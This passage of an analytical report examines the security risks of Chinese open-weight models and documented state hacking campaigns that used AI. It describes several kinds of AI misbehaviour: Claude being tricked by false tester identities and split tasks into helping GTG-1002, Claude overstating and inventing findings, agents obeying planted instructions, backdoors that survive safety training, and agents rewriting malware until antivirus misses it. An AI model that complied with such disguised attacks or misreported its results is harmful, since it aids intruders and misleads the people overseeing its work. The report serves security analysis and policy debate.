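| The developer sees the data and may pass it to the Chinese state | Yes | No, if the surrounding software is sound |
| Outsiders trick the model into doing harm | Yes | Yes |
| Training has left hidden behaviour in the weights | Yes | Yes |
| The developer changes its prices or terms | At once | For later versions only |

### Where the data goes

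Anyone who types into DeepSeek's chatbot sends their words to DeepSeek. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused the company of covertly passing users' data to the party.

That accusation does not apply to downloaded weights, which are only numbers and cannot open a network connection. A separate program feeds text to the model and returns its answers, and that program controls what leaves the computer. A Chinese military project relied on this separation in May 2026 when it asked for DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models that would work entirely on an internal network without internet access, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

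Running a model locally is only as safe as the rest of the system. Developers sometimes ship their own code with the weights, and that code needs the same checks as any other software. An agent that can browse the web or send email can also leak data if somebody tricks it.

### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model complies when it would normally refuse. The victims are usually people other than the model's operator, such as the targets of a phishing campaign. Agent hijacking is more dangerous to the operator. As NIST explains, an attacker plants instructions in an email, website or code repository that the agent will read while it works. The agent receives its owner's instructions and the attacker's as one stream of text, and it may follow the attacker's.

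NIST's 2025 report *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In a simulated environment, agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

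The gaps are large, but the hijacking ratio means little without the underlying rates. A twelvefold difference could be 6 percent against 0.5 percent, or 60 percent against 5 percent. Three of the four American models were closed, so part of the difference may be due to openness rather than country of origin. The government also had a message to promote, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

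Later Chinese models have not all been as weak. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and NIST, which published CAISI's assessment of the model, described its security as mixed. The model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it appeared more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, did badly in tests by Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. In Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues' *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), simple techniques that failed against Claude got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The failure to follow instructions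 should worry a company more if it plans to let the model act on its own.

### Less secure code for Tibet

Some model behaviour appears only under particular conditions. The best public example comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, which tested whether politically sensitive words affect the code that DeepSeek's R1 writes.

The researchers ran the full R1 model themselves and gave it 50 programming tasks. They varied only a phrase in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request. In one version, they told R1 that it was writing code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tried 121 versions and ran each task five times with each, which produced 30,250 answers. A second AI model rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. It was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code, based on a person's ratings of 85 of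 the answers.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt had no added phrase and 27.2 percent of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is 43 percent, or about 8 percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code less secure.

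The Tibet result alone could be due to chance. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2 percent is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the 19 percent baseline. If the answers are independent, one or two gaps that large would be expected by chance in 120 such comparisons. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the words that affected the rate of vulnerable answers included several that Beijing treats as sensitive, and CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for more than one of them.

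R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases. Sometimes it planned the whole program in its reasoning and then replied that it could not help. The researchers ran the raw model, so the refusals came from the weights, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

CrowdStrike did not know the cause but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training R1 to follow those rules may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that association may have affected the code it writes. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment.

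Most American companies have little reason to mention Tibet or Falun Gong in a prompt, so the 19 percent baseline should concern them more. They may also run affected models without knowing it. CrowdStrike found the same biases, often more extreme, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama, an American model, on R1's answers.

### Why testing may miss a planted trigger

CrowdStrike's researchers found these effects because they could guess which words might matter. A saboteur who planted a hidden trigger, or backdoor, would choose one that nobody would guess. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 30 years. Until the trigger appears, the model can score as well as any other on ordinary tests.

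Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations showed in 2024 that a backdoor in a model can survive standard safety training. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Training the model on prompts that provoked bad behaviour taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. Anthropic researchers later detected the backdoor from the model's internal activity, but they already knew it was there.

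No one appears to have publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a model released by a major Chinese developer. This is only modestly reassuring, because a good backdoor would be hard to find. But a developer has reason to avoid the risk, since the weights stay public for any researcher to examine and one discovery could ruin its foreign business. Attackers also have easier methods, such as hiding instructions in an email that an agent may obey.

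### What the House investigators did

The joint House report of 20 November 2026 is the fullest official case against using these models. Two Republicans, Andrew Garbarino, chair of the Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chair of the select committee on China, opened the investigation in April. They first wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. Their staff collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records, and the companies briefed them. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the investigators also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. They also consulted American frontier developers, which have a commercial interest in the outcome.

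Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes what the companies disclosed. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American infrastructure. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer exchanges a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Kimi model, and this became public only after an independent developer worked it out.

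The chairmen reached five findings, which mix documented facts with inferences:

| Finding | What they document | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Americans use Chinese models widely, and much of the use is hard to track | Use at three companies; 41% of a year's downloads from the leading model site | How much use goes unseen |
| Cost, customisation and quality drive adoption | The best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones | That no American model meets the market's needs |
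| Much of China's apparent progress rests on American models | Federal agencies' accusations of distillation; a press report of $500M a year in training data sales | How much of the progress this explains |
| China gives away weights to make other countries dependent | Government plans, state investment and stricter licences | That developers set low prices to serve this strategy |
| The risks are growing | Published security tests | That China would use the weaknesses against American users |

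The evidence of widespread use is good, although a download does not show that anyone used the model. The fourth finding has some support in Chinese documents. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". But academics do not necessarily speak for the government, and companies everywhere cut prices to win customers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China also has a domestic motive, because open models make it cheap to use AI in manufacturing and robotics, and the data from that use can improve the technology.

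### Another Huawei?

Garbarino and Moolenaar compare Chinese AI to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen think AI could be harder to remove, because anyone can copy a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

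Composer 2 supports their point about tracing. The comparison with Huawei is weaker on other points. Huawei's equipment carried live traffic and needed continuing support from the company, whereas a downloaded model is a fixed file that works without contact with its developer. A model can also be much easier to replace. DoorDash told the investigators that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could move most other uses to another model almost immediately.

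A company can still come to depend on the developer for future versions. If the developer charges for its next model or keeps the weights private, the old one will fall behind in ability and in resistance to new attacks. The chairmen note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts warned in July that Beijing might soon change its rules for open models as they approached the frontier.

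The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that wide adoption of Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". This argument is more persuasive for a small company that has built its whole product on one Chinese model than for DoorDash, which can choose among 25 model families.

### Zhipu and the Chinese military

According to an annex to the House report, people associated with the 1st Bureau of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters, most recently in August 2026. The committees believe that the bureau's work includes cyber espionage, and they have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company. But they do not say what the visitors discussed, IANS reported, so the annex does not show that Zhipu took orders, shared data or altered a model.

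The procurement records elsewhere in the report are firmer evidence of military interest. In October 2024, the PLA sought Zhipu's GLM models for an office network. In January 2026, it sought servers for a command system that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek. In a July notice, it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training ground for hackers, and asked for help with "intelligent attack". These notices show what the military wanted to buy, but the committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek.

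Military use does not by itself make a model dangerous to other customers, because armed forces, like any company, can download open weights without the developer's help. A working relationship between Zhipu and military hackers would be more serious, because Zhipu could tell them about weaknesses in its models or deliberately add one. There is not enough public evidence to establish that such a relationship exists.

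### Why companies use them anyway

Local control is a security advantage that closed American models seldom offer. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian owner of the Reuters news agency, runs Qwen entirely on its own infrastructure. A spokesperson said it had "substantially retrained" the model to meet its standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. Retraining can correct known faults, such as repeating Communist Party talking points, which CAISI found DeepSeek models did four times as often as American ones. Hubinger's experiments suggest that retraining is less reliable against unknown faults.

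Weak safeguards can even help defenders. In July 2026 the model-sharing company Hugging Face needed to analyse data from a hack. Leading American models refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2. Chen, Tao and Chen (2026) reported this in *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cited Reuters. The newspaper has an obvious interest in promoting Chinese openness, but the episode shows that models that refuse too much can hinder defenders.

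American companies that want open-weight models also have few domestic choices, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron, Reflection AI's Beam and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Airbnb told Reuters that it relies "overwhelmingly" on American models and runs its few Chinese ones only through approved American providers. Even the US government has used Qwen, on a website for searching proposed federal regulations.

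### Bans, labels and disclosure

Several federal agencies and states banned DeepSeek's app from official devices in early 2025. Those bans address the data risk directly. Garbarino and Moolenaar want to go further and keep all Chinese-developed models out of federal systems and contractors' federal work, with a narrow process for exceptions. They would also bar the models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

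A broad ban is easiest to defend where a failure could do great harm and nobody can rule out hidden behaviour. It has less benefit for routine work on an isolated computer, and officials might have to give up the best open model available. The ban would also treat GLM-5.2 and R1 alike, although CAISI's results suggest they differ in how easily attackers can hijack them.

Enforcing any ban requires knowing where a model came from. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include a provenance standard and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. A buyer could then see that Composer 2 started as Kimi. Officials would still have to decide which models count as Chinese. CrowdStrike, for example, found R1's biases in the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, even though Llama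 is American.

The chairmen also want companies to have an American alternative. They asked President Trump to let developers of American open-weight models use federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use those developers' products, The Jerusalem Post reported. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

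The administration has been more cautious. As of late November it had not restricted Chinese AI companies, but the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring American firms to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage their use without angering industry or Beijing, three people told Reuters. The disclosure would be much more useful if companies also stated whether customers' data stays in the United States and whether anyone has tested the model for hijacking.

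## What did the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025 do with AI?

In September 2025, hackers used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. Nearly all public information about the case comes from Anthropic. The case has become the standard example for people who argue that China already uses AI against its rivals.

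The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said at a hearing in December that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Over the next ten days, the company closed accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

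The hackers used Claude through many customer accounts and hid their location with a private network. They did not break into Anthropic or steal Claude's weights.

### How the hackers got Claude to take part

The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. They connected it to ordinary security tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a model operate other software. They also wrote a program that broke each attack into small jobs, gave the jobs to separate copies of Claude and kept track of the results.

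Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the hackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Each copy of Claude received only its own job, such as checking whether a password worked, so little in its instructions suggested a crime. The hackers also split the work across accounts, which made the campaign harder for Anthropic to spot. Eventually the sustained activity set off Anthropic's automated monitoring, and its staff investigated.

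The disguise worked because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. A tester hired to check a bank's security also scans the network and looks for flaws. At the hearing, Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, suggested that any request to find vulnerabilities should raise "an instant flag". That rule would have caught GTG-1002, but it would also have flagged many honest testers.

### Who did what

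Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparation | Very little | Chose the targets, built the framework and tricked Claude into helping |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once and listed hundreds of services | Gave general directions |
| 3. Finding a way in | Looked for flaws, then wrote and tested attack code | Read the findings and approved the attack |
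| 4. Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| 5. Taking data | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Keeping records | Wrote notes on every stage | Apparently handed continuing access to other teams |

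Anthropic gives timings for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours taking data from a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If those examples were typical, one person could in principle supervise about twenty such jobs at once.

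In its shorter public summary, Anthropic estimates that the human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign. They decided whom to attack, whether to break in, whether to use stolen passwords and what to steal. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, said that hackers could now hand large parts of their work to AI, but that "human orchestration still anchors key elements" (*Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack*, a New York Times story in The Star, 2025).

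### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work is the most quoted number in the case. The full report applies this figure to "tactical" work, meaning the individual steps of an attack. The public summary applies it to "the campaign", and Graham told Congress that Claude automated that share of the campaign's tasks. These measures differ because a campaign also includes choosing the targets, which is not tactical work.

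Anthropic puts the human share of the effort at 10 to 20 percent. It inferred this from the pace and number of requests and from patterns of activity, but it has not published a list of tasks or said how it counted them. The estimate does not seem to come from the timings, because the operator's minutes make up only 3 to 5 percent of the total in the two examples if the short reviews are matched with the short jobs.

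A share of tasks is also a poor measure of how hard or important each task was. Ordinary software has scanned networks automatically for decades, so a model that starts a scan and reads the results can account for a lot of activity without much skill. The tactical share apparently leaves out building the framework, and it cannot include whatever other teams did after the handover. It doesn't measure success either, because Claude's work included failed attempts and false reports.

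Graham also estimated that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. Ten workers out of eleven is 91 percent, so this may be the first estimate in another form. Neither number measures how much AI helped the hackers, because Anthropic did not compare the campaign with what they could have done without it.

Anthropic's public summary first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is hundreds of times slower. Even the corrected pace is too fast for a person to have typed every request. But a simple script can also send several requests a second, so the pace is weaker evidence of how much Claude decided for itself.

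### False findings and ordinary tools

According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings during the campaign and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved by using Claude. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

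How much a model's errors hinder a hacker depends on what it gets wrong. A hacker can find out in seconds that a password is false, but may need an expert to tell whether a technical document is secret. The models that made these errors are also now more than a year old.

The hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and Graham said they used no fundamentally new techniques. Anthropic concludes from this that less skilled groups could now put together similar attacks. More reassuringly, defences that stop ordinary tools should also work when a model operates those tools. Most of the intrusion attempts failed, although Anthropic does not explain why.

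Anthropic could see only what the hackers did with Claude. They may also have used other models or done some of the work by hand, in which case Claude's share of the whole operation was smaller than it appeared. Anthropic wrote that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". That may be right, but Anthropic cannot establish it from records of Claude's use.

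### What security researchers wanted to see

Companies that report a hacking campaign usually publish indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as web domains and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Anthropic published none, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the company for the omission, as heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported. A consultant who goes by Kostas T called Anthropic's report "90% Flex 10% Value".

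Another specialist, known as djnn, complained that readers could verify very little of the report because Anthropic did not name the tools, describe the stolen information or say who was at risk. Both comments appear in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. The article contrasts Anthropic's report with an October report by the security firm Volexity, which included indicators of compromise and covered a different group with suspected links to China.

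Graham partly answered this complaint in December, when he said Anthropic had collected indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other AI developers. That would help the partners, but it would not help other companies check their own networks or let independent researchers test Anthropic's account.

Other critics doubted that Claude had complied so readily. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models would give these attackers what they wanted "90% of the time", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Tentler seems to have misread the number, which is the share of the work Claude did, not the share of requests it obeyed. His broader question is fair. Anthropic's explanation is that the attackers claimed a false identity and split the work into small, innocent-looking jobs. This is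 plausible, but the company did not publish the prompts others would need to test it.

Some critics saw a commercial or political motive behind Anthropic's report. Daniel Card, a cybersecurity researcher, called it "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. LeCun accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

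LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest, because it was a leading publisher of open-weight models. The hackers' misuse of a closed model weakens the case for such models, but Graham used the campaign to argue for them, because Anthropic could detect the hackers and close their accounts only while they were using its service. Anthropic's interests are a good reason to want more evidence, but they do not show that it invented the attack, and Graham repeated the main claims under oath.

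### The evidence against China

Anthropic's report did not explain how the company had identified the hackers as Chinese, but Graham gave three reasons a month later. Technical evidence from the hackers' private network pointed to China, and the targets resembled those that Chinese state hackers were known to pursue. The hackers also kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays.

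The working hours are weak evidence by themselves, because Taiwan, Singapore and several other places share China's time zone, and hackers can fake a schedule. The holidays would be more distinctive, but China had no public holiday in September 2025, so that evidence presumably comes from activity before or after the attacks Anthropic described. The network evidence may be the strongest of the three, but Anthropic has not published it.

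None of these reasons shows who gave the orders. Anthropic's report calls the group "Chinese state-sponsored", while Graham told Congress that the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored it. He did not explain the change, and his evidence does not show whether the orders came from an intelligence officer, a contractor or a party official.

China rejected the accusation the day after the report came out. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025) records that Lin was "not familiar with the specifics" but called such accusations groundless. He said China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law, but he did not address any detail of the case. His complaint about missing evidence was reasonable at the time, because Anthropic had not yet given its reasons for the accusation.

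According to SC Media, the security community usually looks for technical indicators, third-party validation and government statements to support a claim of this kind. More than a year later, no victim appears to have come forward, and no government appears to have published its own finding about who was responsible. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, now has an entry that attributes the campaign to a group with a "likely China nexus". But nearly all of the entry relies on one cited source, apparently Anthropic's report, so it is not independent confirmation.

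In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee about people who had used "an AI tool" for extortion the previous August. Defense One (2026) described that operation as run from China, but Gabbard's statement does not confirm the September campaign. Her description closely matches a criminal case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 without blaming China. The victims included health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions, none of which are on Anthropic's list of GTG-1002's targets.

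Victims and governments often keep quiet about espionage, so their silence is only weak evidence against Anthropic's account. The account is most credible on what the hackers asked Claude to do, because Anthropic has the records. The link to the Chinese state is plausible, but the public has to rely on Anthropic's judgement for it.

### How Congress described the case

Congress at first described the campaign carefully. On 26 November 2025, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a letter inviting him to testify. The three Republican chairmen who signed it correctly distinguished the roughly 30 targets from the "several successful compromises" and mentioned the fabricated passwords. The committee's announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the campaign "AI-assisted" and "partially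 autonomous", which describes it better than "AI-orchestrated", the term in Anthropic's title.

Members were less careful at the hearing three weeks later, where Graham testified for Anthropic:

| Member | What he said | What Anthropic had reported |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Brecheen, Oklahoma Republican | Hackers can now run complex attacks "with little to no human interaction" | People chose the targets and approved the main steps |
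| Seth Magaziner, Rhode Island Democrat | It was the "first-ever AI-powered cyber attack against our country" that was publicly known | It was the first known attack that AI had carried out mostly by itself; Anthropic did not say how many targets were American |
| Andy Ogles, Tennessee Republican | It was "an intentional attack to undermine the United States" | It was espionage against targets in several countries |
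| Morgan Luttrell, Texas Republican | The hackers might be "sleeping inside the program" | They had used Claude but had not broken into Anthropic |

Graham corrected Luttrell but did not challenge the other statements. His written testimony describes the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may well be American, but the public record does not show that the campaign was mainly an attack on the United States.

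Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* also mistakenly reported that Claude Code had "infiltrated 30 organizations". That was the number of organizations targeted, and not all of them were breached.

### What politicians used it to argue for

Magaziner and Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, attacked President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China at the hearing. The campaign is only indirect evidence for their position. GTG-1002 used a model running on American computers, so a ban on chip sales would not have stopped it.

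Graham made a better argument for the controls. He said that with enough chips, Chinese developers could train models that were equally good at hacking but lacked American safeguards, and American companies would no longer see the attacks coming. He also said the hackers "had to use our systems" because American models were the best. That would answer the security researcher known as The Grugq, who mockingly asked why Chinese hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. But Anthropic cannot know that they had no alternative, because it sees only what happens on Claude. The alternatives have also improved since then, notably Zhipu's open-weight models.

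Graham also urged Congress to put CAISI into law and expand its work. CAISI was already testing Claude models before their release under a voluntary agreement, Graham told the committee. Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but they do not catch customers who misuse it, so the campaign is a stronger argument for monitoring accounts than for testing models.

Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the committee's senior Democrat, used the case to criticise the loss of hundreds of employees that year at CISA, the cyber defence agency. A Just Security commentary called for better cyber defences and limits on the spread of dangerous AI abilities, partly to "solidify U.S. technical leadership" over China.

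Thanedar's call for Congress to renew the 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks fits the facts of the case better than the other proposals. The law, which was due to expire the next month, gives companies legal protection when they share such information. Each victim of GTG-1002 could see only its own network, whereas Anthropic could see the same hackers working on many targets at once. But when Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, asked how much the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see when somebody misuses an AI tool in this way, Graham did not know.

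## What other use of AI in state cyber operations has been documented?

Besides GTG-1002, technology companies have reported AI use by hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Most of these hackers used chatbots and coding assistants for ordinary work such as research and debugging, but a few built systems of agents that carried out parts of an intrusion. The American government also openly plans to use AI in offensive cyber operations. Some information about its budgets and suppliers is public, but almost none about the operations themselves.

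### Russia

The most detailed Russian case is GTG-20006, an espionage operation that Anthropic described in its September 2026 threat report. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and companies that make military drones. Anthropic's count includes organisations that appeared only in the hackers' plans or reconnaissance, so CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* overstates the result when it says the campaign "hit" more than 20.

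The thefts Anthropic lists were still serious. The hackers copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts. They stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. They also took email records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. They broke into at least three hotel Wi-Fi providers and sent guests to pages offering malware, aiming to reach travellers connected with Ukraine.

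They gained access mainly through device code phishing. A hacker starts a login on his own computer, receives a short code, and tricks the victim into entering it on the real login page, which gives the hacker access without a password. Agents running on Claude researched and registered the web domains, sent the emails, and watched for victims who responded.

The hackers also automated their response to antivirus software. Security companies publish signatures, which are distinctive patterns from malware they have already seen, and hackers normally have to rewrite a tool once its signature is out. GTG-20006 gave that job to AI:

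1. Agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware.
2. If a product did, the agents changed the code and rebuilt the program.
3. They repeated this until no product detected it.
4. They placed the new version on a disposable server for the next attack.

Anthropic concludes that attackers can now get past defences faster than defenders can build them, "at least in theory". The caution is sensible because many security products also look for suspicious behaviour, such as a program reading every saved password, which rewriting the code doesn't necessarily hide. Anthropic gives no figures for how quickly the agents worked or how long each new version went undetected.

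Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that ties the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments identify with the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. One operator spoke Russian, and the methods and targets fitted Russian espionage. Anthropic stated a level of confidence for GTG-1002 but not for this attribution. However, outsiders have more to check this time, because Anthropic published indicators of compromise and Microsoft had already described the hotel Wi-Fi method in July.

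Anthropic argues in the same report that skill no longer shows who is behind an operation, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that once required a team. If so, skilful methods are poor evidence of state involvement, and the case for Russian involvement has to rest more on the choice of targets.

In other Russian cases, the malware itself used AI. In November 2025, Google reported the first malware it had seen that queries a language model while running. One example, PROMPTSTEAL, used a model to write commands for collecting documents and system information from a victim's computer. Google and the Ukrainian government linked it to attacks on Ukraine by APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder, one of those named in The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks*. It is an open-weight model from the Chinese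 company Alibaba, and the hackers accessed it through Hugging Face, an American company.

AI played a smaller part in two malware families that Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described in May. Suspected Russian hackers used CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM against Ukrainian organisations, and both contain harmless filler code that a model probably wrote to hide the harmful parts. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. Comments in CANFAIL identify the blocks of code that do nothing.

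### China

It is much harder to tell whether a government was behind GTG-10007, the main Chinese hacking case in Anthropic's September report. The operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Two were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One of the two had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

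The group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions. It stole student data from an education technology company and got into a retailer's live systems. It also retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

The group spent much of its effort looking for zero-days, flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about. Its agents loaded the software from network devices into a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code into readable code. They looked for likely flaws, wrote attack code and tested it on laboratory copies of the product, then revised the code until it worked. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Models often report flaws that turn out to be harmless, but the group did confirm several flaws in a major security product in its own laboratory.

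Thirteen other agents ran on a schedule and collected public material, including contract notices from American military websites. A linked system scored the material and summarised it in the style of intelligence reports. Anthropic calls the whole operation espionage and says the collection matched state intelligence priorities.

None of this establishes that the Chinese state directed the group. Anthropic does not identify an agency that ordered the work, paid for it or received the results. A private group hoping to sell to the government could easily guess what the government wants. China has a market for this kind of work. According to a March 2025 US indictment, the Chinese contractor i-Soon hacked some victims on its own initiative and then tried to sell the data to Chinese security agencies. The students may have worked for such a contractor or been building a portfolio for job interviews.

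The location of the intrusions is another reason for doubt. According to Anthropic, the automated workflows targeted organisations around the world, but the operators "concentrated hands-on efforts exclusively on domestic China victims". Foreign espionage would not normally focus on domestic victims. The Chinese intrusions could have been crime, practice, domestic spying or even authorised security tests. Anthropic does not explain how its statement fits with the records from Southeast Asia, though the automated workflows may have retrieved those without much human involvement.

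Anthropic said that two of the operators were undergraduates, and it did not identify the others. Press accounts simplified this. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, for example, says that Anthropic traced the operation to two undergraduates.

Google has reported several groups with firmer links to China, usually doing less with AI. UNC2814 told Google's Gemini model that it was a security expert checking a router for flaws. APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on software that probably manages a chain of relay devices, which hackers use to hide where an attack comes from. In a more advanced case, a suspected Chinese group ran AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google did not say in its May report that either attack succeeded.

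Google's September report described how two hacking groups used or tried to use AI. UNC6508, a China-linked group, attacked American medical facilities and ran its own copy of a model on cloud computers it had hijacked, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. A different Chinese espionage group tried to build an agent that could study a target and choose its next step, but did not succeed, CyberInsider reported.

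### The July attack on Taiwan

An AI system reportedly attacked Taiwan's government in July 2026. The Israeli company Dream, which investigated the attack, found an archive of about 1,400 of the attackers' working files. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* says the system ran up to eight agents at a time, in 12 waves over about four days. It mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

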